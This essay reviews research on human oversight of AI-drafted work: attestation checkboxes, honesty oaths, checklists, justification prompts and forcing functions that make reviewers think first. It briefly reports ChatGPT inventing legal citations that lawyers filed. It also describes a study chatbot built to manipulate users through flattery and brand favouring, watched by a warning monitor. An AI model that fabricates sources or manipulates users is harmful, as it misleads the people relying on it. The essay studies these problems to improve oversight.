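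The effect of money suggests that some people click through because they have little to lose, not because they can no longer pay attention. This may have been true of Anthropic's testers. Losing money seemed to reduce mistakes less than the prospect of losing it did. People who lost more on their first mistake made fewer mistakes later, but the correlation was only 0.13.

Busse and colleagues warn that losing a few cents is a poor model of real harm. An employer that copied the scheme could only penalise the wrong approvals it discovered, as with the audited email dialogs. Penalising wrong approvals but not wrong rejections could also lead reviewers to reject too much. In the experiment, refusing a sound message cost people only the few cents they would have earned by accepting it.

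### Copying a number to log in

Login systems have a version of this problem. Many companies protect accounts by sending an approval request to the owner's phone after someone enters the password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger repeated requests until the owner taps "approve" by mistake or to make the requests stop.

Number matching is a response to this attack. The login screen displays a number, and the owner has to type it into her phone to approve the login. Microsoft made this compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in 2023. An owner who is logging in herself can copy the number in a few seconds, but if an attacker is logging in, the number is on the attacker's screen and she doesn't know what to type. A random guess at a two-digit number would be right about once in 100 attempts.

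Repetition should do little to weaken number matching, because the protection doesn't rely on the account owner being suspicious. Even if she is habituated to the requests, she can't approve a stranger's without the number on the stranger's screen. This conclusion comes from how the system works, not from a measured fall in stolen accounts. An attacker can still get around number matching by phoning the owner, pretending to be from the IT department and reading the number out to her.

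### What typing can verify

These results suggest that a forced action works best when people can't complete it without the information that would expose an error. Clicking and waiting require no information. Swiping draws people's eyes to the right line, but they can swipe without reading it. Copying a publisher's name requires people to look at every letter, but they can copy a fake name as easily as the real one.

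With patient re-entry and number matching, the software also checks what the user enters. A doctor enters details of the patient she has in mind, and the software compares them with the open record. An account owner enters a number from another screen, and the software compares it with the login she is about to approve. Because the correct answer comes from somewhere other than the prompt, a mistake can make the action fail even if the person doesn't notice it.

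The insurer could use the same idea. The software could hide the sum payable in the draft, ask the reviewer to enter the amount from the claim file, and compare the two. That would catch a wrong amount even if she was barely paying attention, as long as she copied the right figure from the file. It would work for names, dates and policy numbers too. But these are also the details that software can most easily check by itself. If the amount is always in the same field of the claim file, the insurer doesn't need a person to copy it.

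Reviewers are more useful for judging whether the reasoning is sound, and retyping details doesn't test that. Suppose a draft refuses a claim for water damage because the policy excludes floods, but the water came from a burst pipe. The customer's name, the policy number, the sum and the wording of the exclusion could all be correct. A reviewer could retype them all and still send out the wrong decision because she didn't notice that a burst pipe isn't a flood.

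GitHub, a website where developers store code, makes people type a project's name before they delete it. This helps prevent them from deleting the wrong project, but it doesn't help them judge whether deleting the right one is a good idea. Someone approving an AI agent's command could likewise retype the name of the folder it will change, and might then notice that the agent has chosen the wrong folder. But if the command runs a script, typing the script's name won't show them what its code will do.

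The insurer could ask the reviewer to write a sentence explaining why the exclusion applies. That would be harder to do without thinking, but she could paraphrase the draft's explanation, and the software couldn't check her answer by matching it against a record. She might do better if she had to decide the claim before seeing the draft, as in designs that make people wait for the AI's advice. But then she would be doing much of the work the insurer bought the AI to do.

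## Does signing a statement of review make people review?

A reviewer can get past a tick-box more easily than a field that requires the sum payable, because the software can't check whether a tick is true. The insurer's "I have reviewed this" can therefore help only by influencing the reviewer. It may remind her to be honest, so she reads the draft to avoid lying. It may make her answerable, if she expects someone to question her when a draft turns out to be wrong. Or it may just draw her attention back to the draft, as a sticky note on the screen would.

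### The rise and fall of signing at the top

The best-known evidence for honesty reminders came from a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top rather than in the usual place at the bottom. In their first experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for a dollar each, then reported their scores on a mock tax form. The declaration included the words "I carefully examined this return". Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. A field experiment with 13,488 car-insurance customers seemed to confirm the result, and governments began putting it into practice.

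*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new experiments with 5,794 people, none of which found that signing first reduced cheating. All five of the original authors co-wrote the paper. One of the experiments repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect a tenth as large as the original one.

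The team also published the old data. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, worked with anonymous researchers and showed that someone had fabricated the car-insurance figures. As many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. The bloggers could not tell from the data who was responsible. The journal retracted the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*. Data Colada's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) presents evidence that someone had also altered the puzzle experiment's data by moving rows from one group to another. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after years of data-fraud allegations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Harvard Revokes Tenure of Business School Professor Francesca Gino* (2025). She denies the allegations and has sued the university, according to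 Poets & Quants' *After losing tenure Francesco Gino maintains her innocence* (2025).

All of this concerns where to put a signature. Kristal and colleagues say explicitly that they don't answer whether signing is better than not signing, but they do offer a little evidence. In one of their experiments, people rolled dice and reported the total for lottery tickets, and they exaggerated about as much whether they signed first, signed last or didn't sign. Outside the laboratory, vendors in one American test declared more sales to the government after a signature box was added to a form that had none. In a test in Guatemala, adding a second signature to a tax form showed no benefit.

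### Honesty oaths

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) compared oaths with no oath in a much larger experiment. In it, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money in a sorting task, reported their own earnings, and paid 35% of what they reported as a "tax" that went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by under-reporting. Most first had to agree to one of 21 oaths, while 953 had no oath. The researchers measured tax compliance, the share of their true income that people reported.

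On average, an oath raised compliance from 82.3% to 86.2%. The table gives some of the wordings, the last five of which each added something to the plain promise or made it more specific.

| Oath | Average compliance | Players who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to report the income from this task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
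| Acknowledgement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Acknowledgement that lying takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Promise made to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Oaths that named the exact behaviour or stated the rule did best, and appeals to character or trust did little. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that a vague oath leaves people room to tell themselves they haven't broken it. The ranking is not secure, though, because ten of the 21 oaths clearly beat having no oath, but none clearly beat the plain promise once the team allowed for the number of comparisons. The researchers who had proposed and chosen the oaths couldn't predict the ranking (the correlation between their forecasts and the results was 0.07), so an organisation has little reason to trust its own intuition about wording.

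Retyping an oath worked about as well as ticking a box (86.7% against 85.8%), and across all 21 oaths there was no reliable sign that the benefit of retyping depended on the wording. Retyping did appear to help with the most successful wording, which produced a gain of 12.6 percentage points when retyped and 5.0 when ticked. On the strength of such results, IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) advises employers to have people retype or sign their oaths. But only two of the oaths showed this advantage, and with so many comparisons, one would be likely to appear by chance.

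The bigger difficulty is that telling the truth in this game took no effort, because the players knew what they had earned and only had to type it. A reviewer who hasn't read a draft has to go back and spend three minutes with the claim file to make "I have reviewed this" true. She may also tick the box sincerely because she thinks skimming the letter counts as a review.

Suppose, even so, that the best oath made reviewers read about 13 more drafts in every 100, matching the increase in honest players. If they caught a third of the errors in those drafts, as the doctors in Biro's study did with AI-written messages, the detection rate would rise by about four percentage points. That estimate is generous, because each player took the oath once, while the insurer's reviewer ticks her box 200 times a day. Zickfeld and colleagues did not test repetition, but they found that an oath immediately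 before the report worked slightly better than one before the sorting task. They take this as a reason to ask how long the effect lasts.

The hint about specific wording is probably the most useful one for the insurer. "I compared the sum and the policy clause with the claim file" leaves less room for a sincere mistake about what reviewing means than "I have reviewed this" does. New employees can also learn from it what they are supposed to do. No one has tested whether it makes people catch more errors.

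### Having to justify a prescription

The best evidence that having to answer for decisions changes how professionals work comes from research on antibiotic prescribing. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, where they rarely help. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In some practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for an infection that didn't call for one had to type a justification, which went into the patient's record where colleagues could see it. If they typed nothing, the record displayed "no justification given". They could avoid both by cancelling the order.

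Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of such visits to 5.2% in practices with this prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. All the clinicians had received some education about the guidelines and knew they were in a study, which may partly explain why the control practices also improved. The prompt accounted for a further drop of about seven percentage points.

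The researchers then switched off the justification prompt. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the following year, inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the control group's rate continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who had instead received monthly emails comparing them with the best performers kept more of their improvement, and their rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%.

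The prompt was still working after a year and a half, and it worked only while it was in place. That persistence contrasts with the three-week decline in the phone experiment, but clinicians can't have seen the prompt often. They had 7,489 visits for these infections in the follow-up year, or about 30 per clinician. If visits were about as frequent during the trial, even a doctor who prescribed antibiotics every time would have seen the prompt for such an infection less than once a week.

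It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from being answerable to others, because cancelling the order was also the quickest way to avoid typing a justification. A group whose notes nobody else could see would have separated the two explanations, but the trial had no such group. Either way, people had to justify only the doubtful choice, whereas the insurer's box comes with every draft.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same prompt, found no significant effect on prescribing for these infections. The prescribing rate across all clinicians fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, which left little room for the prompt to make a visible difference. This doesn't contradict the larger trial, but it shows how much prescribing can change without the prompt.

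### Reasons that nobody acts on

Hospitals have spent much longer asking clinicians to give reasons, usually for overriding a drug alert. The reasons they enter are often worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors were supposed to pick a reason from a menu. For 38% of the overrides, they picked "no overridden reason selected". Doctors typed their own reason in 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh" or a row of Cs.

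The menu also included "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction", which is very close to the insurer's attestation. Doctors chose it 329,606 times, but they overrode only 310,096 drug interaction alerts in the whole period. The software recorded one reason per override, so doctors must have attached at least 19,510 of those statements to alerts about something else, such as a duplicate order or a dose. Some of the others may have been true, but nobody could tell which from the log.

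A specific statement can be just as unreliable. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied doctors around Boston who had overridden serious interaction alerts. One reason the doctors could select was "will monitor as recommended", meaning that they would order blood tests or other checks. The researchers reviewed patients' charts for 121 such overrides that were reasonable as long as the monitoring took place, and found that it had in 43 of them (36%). They had sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the rate among all doctors may be higher. Many of these doctors presumably meant to monitor their patients but forgot, and the software did nothing to follow up.

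Whether anyone reads the reasons doesn't seem to fully explain why these results differ from those of the antibiotic trial. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* covers US Veterans Affairs medical centres, where pharmacists could use the reasons when they verified an order. The software required a reason for every critical alert, but doctors still entered "no reason provided" in 53% of cases, and only 20% of the reasons for critical alerts were useful to the pharmacists. Having a reader therefore isn't enough if the order goes through whatever the doctor writes. In the antibiotic trial, an empty box left an embarrassing mark on the chart, and there were far fewer boxes to fill in.

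### Ticking a box without reading

If an attestation works by directing attention, the reviewer has to notice what it says, and there is plenty of evidence that people don't. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Nearly everyone accepted the terms of service, typically after less than a minute, although reading them would have taken about 15 minutes. A clause in the terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed it.

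Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, tested whether this habit spreads to other dialogs. They showed a consent request to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying the request's wording and buttons. People were more likely to accept when the request looked like a software licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that emphasised a free choice made them less likely to accept, perhaps because the request then looked less like a licence agreement. More than half decided within eight seconds, too little time to read the text. The users had gone out of their way to protect their privacy, so indifference to the subject is an unlikely explanation.

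Unlike participants in most of the habituation experiments, these users did not have to be habituated first, because they had already spent years dismissing licence agreements. The insurer's reviewer has too, and the checkbox beside "I have reviewed this" looks much like the one beside "I have read and agree to the terms".

Unlike customers accepting licence terms, reviewers are hired to read. Skipping the terms is mostly sensible, because hardly anybody suffers for it and customers usually can't negotiate them anyway. Medicine offers a closer comparison, because trained staff sign for checks that can save a patient's life.

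### Checks on paper and checks in practice

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them, and both then sign. The second nurse is supposed to work out the dose independently, before hearing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

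Nurses independently checked 36 of those doses, or 1%. For another 92.5%, one nurse told the other something that could influence her, such as the expected dose. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. Errors were about as common after the influenced checks as without a proper double-check. Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether checking that way would have been better. The results do suggest that a second signature adds little when the second person starts from the first one's answer, as a reviewer does when she opens an AI's draft.

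When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps they checked more carefully because they had their own reason to worry about that dose. These nurses may also have been more careful in general, or had more time that day.

Surgical checklists show an even starker gap between record and practice. Before the first incision, the team is supposed to stop and confirm details aloud, including the patient's identity and the planned operation. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at a children's hospital. The records showed the checklist as complete every time, but no team carried out every item, and teams did an average of four of the 13.

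This may be why checklists have had such different results. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world, with training and with researchers present to collect data, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When Ontario made checklists compulsory, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and neither study had a randomised control group. But if Ontario's teams completed the form the way the children's hospital did, many patients were recorded as having had checks that their teams did not do.

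### Certifying AI-assisted work in court

Lawyers had to vouch for their filings long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer signed a brief despite not having read the cases it cited. A colleague had researched the brief with ChatGPT, and several of the cases did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

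Some judges responded by asking lawyers to sign another statement. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI for their filings or that a human would check anything it wrote. Lawyers filed this certificate once per case, when they first appeared. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a certificate for individual filings but dropped the idea in 2024 after lawyers objected, many of them arguing that existing rules already covered the problem.

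Nobody appears to have compared the rate of invented citations in courts that require such certificates with the rate in courts that don't. Courts have continued to find invented citations. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued hundreds of decisions about material invented by AI, from many countries and often involving people without a lawyer. These decisions don't prove that certificates fail, because lawyers' use of AI was growing quickly over the same period, and a catalogue of failures can't be used to count the lawyers who checked their citations because they had promised to.

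The continuing cases are still discouraging, because making people answerable for what they sign should work well in court. A citation either exists or doesn't, looking it up takes a minute, and the other side has good reason to check. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at a large firm added citations invented by ChatGPT to two motions, and two colleagues whose names were also on the motions did not check the citations. The judge removed all three lawyers from the case. She observed that if fines and embarrassment were enough to deter lawyers, there would be fewer earlier cases for her to cite.

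Starr's certificate is specific about what lawyers must do, as the better honesty oaths were. Its timing is weaker, because a promise made at the start of a case may be months old when a lawyer adds a citation. A statement on each filing would come at the right moment, but a busy lawyer would soon sign it as automatically as she already signs the filing itself. The court could instead ask for a copy of every cited case or a link to it, so that nobody would have to rely on the lawyer's word that she had looked.

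### Signing an AI-written note

Clinicians who use AI scribes sign the resulting notes and become responsible for them. In its 2025 guidance on these products, NHS England expects clinicians to review the text before approving it. Some clinicians add a line to the note saying that AI helped write it and that they have checked it.

No trial seems to have compared medical notes with and without a signed statement of review, though one would be simple to run. Researchers could plant errors in draft notes and divide doctors into three groups. One group would approve the notes without a statement, another would sign a general statement, and the third would sign a statement naming the drugs, doses and allergies they had compared with the recording.

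Until someone does this, the evidence from elsewhere gives little reason for confidence. A medical note is long and mostly right, and its worst errors may be omissions. A doctor usually signs at the end of a clinic, when her memory of the first patient has faded. Her note has no opponent looking for faults, as a lawyer's brief does. The patient might notice an error if they read the note. Otherwise, a false statement of review could stay in the record for years, and the next doctor might trust the note more because of it.

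### Does an attestation only move the blame?

A cynic would say that the signed statement was never meant to improve review. The organisation chooses the AI system, sets the pace and collects the savings, and when something goes wrong it can produce a log with the reviewer's name on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments use human oversight to justify tools that the overseers can't correct.

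The insurer's own figures support the charge. If a proper check takes three minutes, 200 drafts take ten hours, so a reviewer with an eight-hour day must either tick the box falsely for some drafts or miss her target. Whoever designed her job could have worked this out. A false statement may also be worse for the organisation than no statement, because a manager who sees 200 ticks has no reason to ask whether the workload is possible.

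But responsibility can be useful even if it is unwelcome. When nobody in particular is responsible for a letter, everyone can assume that somebody else has read it. There is also some direct evidence that accountability makes people check machines more carefully. In a simulated flying task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to report, and followed the aid less often when it was wrong. Participants held accountable for other things showed no such benefit, so it matters what people expect to be asked about. If employers ask reviewers to account for their speed, the reviewers may work faster without checking more carefully.

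The same researchers had less success with 25 professional pilots (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). Telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not they had been told they were accountable. Careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible, in which case no wording would make a careless pilot careful. As professionals, the pilots may also have felt accountable before the experiment.

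A reviewer who only signs an attestation knows just that someone might hold her to it. In the experiments where consequences improved behaviour, they were much more concrete: a mark on the patient's chart, an upcoming interview, a lost bonus for a wrong click or, in the audited email dialogs, a lockout. The insurer could get closer to this by rechecking a few approved drafts each week and going through them with the person who signed. It would also have to give her time to check and an honest alternative to ticking the box, such as a button that sends a draft back marked "not fully checked". If reviewers pressed it 80 times a day, the insurer would at least know that 80 drafts a day weren't being fully checked.

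## Do prompts that make people think first reduce acceptance of wrong AI advice?

Even a reviewer who has time to check, and whose manager asks about her decisions, can go wrong by starting from the AI's answer. For example, she might read the AI's letter refusing a water damage claim, find that it makes sense, and never ask what she would have decided from the claim file alone. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to prevent this by making her think about the claim herself.

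The idea comes from medical diagnosis. Doctors who get a diagnosis wrong often know enough to get it right, but settle too early on an explanation that seems to fit. A forcing function interrupts them as they decide. It might be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" to reconsider, or an instruction to explicitly rule out an alternative. As Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos explain in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the theory is that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb and switch to slower, analytical thinking only when something prompts them to.

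Medical trials of such prompts have had mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than training about biases did. But in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave medical professionals written cases designed to mislead them, and those who used a forcing tool made about as many errors as those who didn't. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) cites another negative result, a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014) titled "Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning".

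### Faulty advice about food

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions with AI advice on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each question, participants saw a picture of a meal and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else.

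Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had one of three forcing designs:

- advice on request, which appeared only if they clicked a button
- deciding first, then seeing the advice and having the chance to change their answer
- waiting 30 seconds for the advice, while a message said that the AI was processing the image

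Another group had no AI. The table pools the designs of each type.

| Result | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first cut agreement with the AI's wrong suggestion by a quarter and more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Wrong advice with an immediate explanation lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and making people think first recovered only 19 of those points.

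The benefit was less clear for the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think first raised the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 9%. Agreement with the AI's complete suggestion in these cases fell from 30% to 26%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not clearly differ from one another, and waiting did about as well as deciding first. But the insurer's timer works differently from the wait in the experiment, where people spent 30 seconds with only the meal to look at before they saw the advice. The insurer's 15 seconds start when the draft is already on the screen, so the reviewer can spend them absorbing the AI's answer. Showing her the claim file for 15 seconds before the draft would be closer to what the experiment tested.

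The results may also overstate how well forcing functions work, because the researchers excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This was a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but an employer has to rely on its inattentive reviewers too.

### Does forcing make people reject good advice?

Forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong but hardly changed accuracy over all the questions, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on three of the 12 questions that counted in each half of the experiment. The table therefore implies that, when the AI was right, people with immediate explanations removed the right ingredient on about 72% of questions, and people with forcing designs on about 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022)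 also describes the experiment as having reduced reliance on correct advice.

Rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. When errors are rare, the five-point drop applies to far more cases than the 19-point gain. If both figures carried over to the insurer's 200 drafts a day, the reviewer would catch about 0.8 more of the four wrong drafts and mishandle about ten more of the 196 good ones. On these figures, the two effects cancel out when about one answer in five is wrong.

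This calculation is rough, since it uses rounded averages and the five-point drop could be due to chance. The two mistakes also differ in seriousness. Ten unnecessary corrections may take up an hour of a colleague's time, whereas one wrongly refused claim could cost a customer thousands of pounds. Even so, a design that works when a quarter of the advice is wrong may do more harm than good when only 2% of it is.

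Other ways of improving people's reliance on AI have had similarly inconsistent results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people distinguish good advice from bad. The interventions, which included explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about people who review the same kind of work every day.

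### Do people dislike the designs that work?

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 with immediate explanations and 3.72 with the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not more difficult.

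The evidence for a trade-off is mostly a correlation. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. Effective designs may have annoyed them, but people who noticed the AI's mistakes also had good reason to trust it less. If that explains the correlation, the low ratings were a sign that people were catching the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those above the median, agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% with forcing. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. They conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think.

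That conclusion may be too strong. The share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong rose clearly in both groups, by 21 points in the first and 17 in the second. The groups differed more on the whole task, where fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others. A clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other doesn't prove that the groups responded differently. People who enjoy thinking also lost trust in the AI under forcing (from 3.89 to 3.56), while the others' trust stayed the same.

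People's dislike of a prompt matters most where they can switch it off. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to tolerate friction that would make ordinary consumers give up on a tool. The insurer's employees can't opt out of the prompts, but they can put less thought into them.

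### Questioning an AI's plan

Reviewers now often judge long documents and plans instead of single answers. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on 214 people who each completed five writing tasks in about an hour. For each task, an AI produced a step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried through to the draft.

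Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered any forcing questions, then rated both documents again and wrote feedback. One group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

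People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and those who did the "what if" exercise accepted the most. The only clear difference was between these two groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but neither group differed clearly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that looking for assumptions was better than clicking "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions also wrongly rejected the fewest sound drafts, though that could also be chance.

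The researchers' analysis of overall accuracy is hard to interpret. In the raw results, the assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by the group with both exercises, the control group and the "what if" group. A statistical model in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite order, with accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group. It also reverses which tasks were easier. The model may have been predicting mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the assumptions group was right about 67% of the time and the control group 48%, which would be a substantial benefit. However, the appendix gives conflicting results on whether that difference could be due to chance.

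Separate interviews with 12 people suggest how the questions might help. People who had skipped the plan had to look at it, and both exercises often sent them back to the source documents. When asked about assumptions, one person who had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start realised that the AI had relied on information it didn't have. Another complained that the "what if" exercise "interrupted my thought process".

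In the main experiment, people found the combined exercises more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not clearly reduce overreliance. These ratings were misleading in the opposite direction from those Buçinca and colleagues describe. So an organisation can't choose a prompt by asking reviewers which one they like, or by assuming that the one they dislike works.

### Biased and manipulative advice

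Forcing functions have also failed where mistakes could be serious. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*) studied decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric care. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's decisions, particularly among those with a low need for cognition.

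Bias may be unusually hard to remove with prompts that make people think first. A reviewer can spot a wrong ingredient by looking at the picture, but a biased recommendation can look reasonable in every individual case. Someone may notice the bias only by comparing many cases and seeing that the AI treats one group more harshly, and thinking longer about a single case doesn't provide that comparison.

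Changing the advice itself worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged something about the case without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased. The insurer's AI could similarly list the facts and clauses relevant to a claim without recommending a refusal, though it would then be less useful for writing letters.

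Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a warning works better with a forcing function. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn people when it detected a tactic. Without any warning, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With a plain warning, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other rates.

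The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention that people needed to judge the recommendation, but they didn't measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the extra step did harm, but it gives designers little reason to assume that requiring more effort protects people better. The comparison also covers only manipulative recommendations, so a warning that made people distrust all the chatbot's advice would have looked just as successful.

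People could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The plain warning changed what people did but did not clearly make them better at recognising manipulative tactics, so they may struggle when the detector misses a manipulative message.

### Does the effect last?

None of these results shows whether people habituate to forcing functions. In the food experiment, people answered 13 questions with each design, including one for practice, and the whole session took about 15 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues report averages, but not whether the effect changed from the first question to the last. Ghosh's participants answered their forcing questions five times, but they all did the tasks in the same order and the tasks contained different errors, so any change over the hour could reflect the tasks. In the chatbot experiment, people faced ten decisions, and the last one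 in each conversation always involved the same tactic, so its effect is hard to separate from fatigue.

Short experiments can show whether a design helps people who are new to it, and may even include some early habituation. But the food experiment had only 13 questions, and the insurer's reviewer, at 200 drafts a day, would get through that many drafts in about half an hour. The short wait in hospital ordering software kept most of its effect for two years, but doctors only had to confirm which patient they had in mind.

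Each forcing function might lose its effect as reviewers get used to it. They could learn to request the advice immediately, look at their phones while they wait for it, or pick the first assumption on the list. *Who Does What* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing functions can even worsen automation bias, and connects this with alert fatigue among physicians.

The benefit of having reviewers decide first might last longer, because the software can compare their decisions with the AI's and flag any disagreement. Even a fairly careless decision could then expose an error. But suppose a reviewer is wrong on 10% of claims on her own, and the AI is wrong on 2%. In 1,000 claims, she would be right and the AI wrong about 18 times, and the AI would be right and she wrong about 98 times. She would soon learn that a disagreement usually means she has made a mistake. It would then be sensible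 to make a habit of switching to the AI's answer, but she would end up accepting most of the 18 AI errors her first answers had caught.

To find out how the effect of a forcing function changes over time, researchers would need to follow two groups of reviewers for weeks, one with a forcing function and one without, and place wrong advice at random throughout. The second group is needed because people's trust in an AI may rise or fall simply as they get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for designing experiments of this kind.

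### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer another explanation for why people accept wrong advice. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps without realising it. Someone can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort, so people will verify only if checking is easy enough, or being right matters enough, to make it worthwhile.

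On this account, explanations often fail because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. To check an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question, for example, a person still has to read the passage. An explanation should help when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check.

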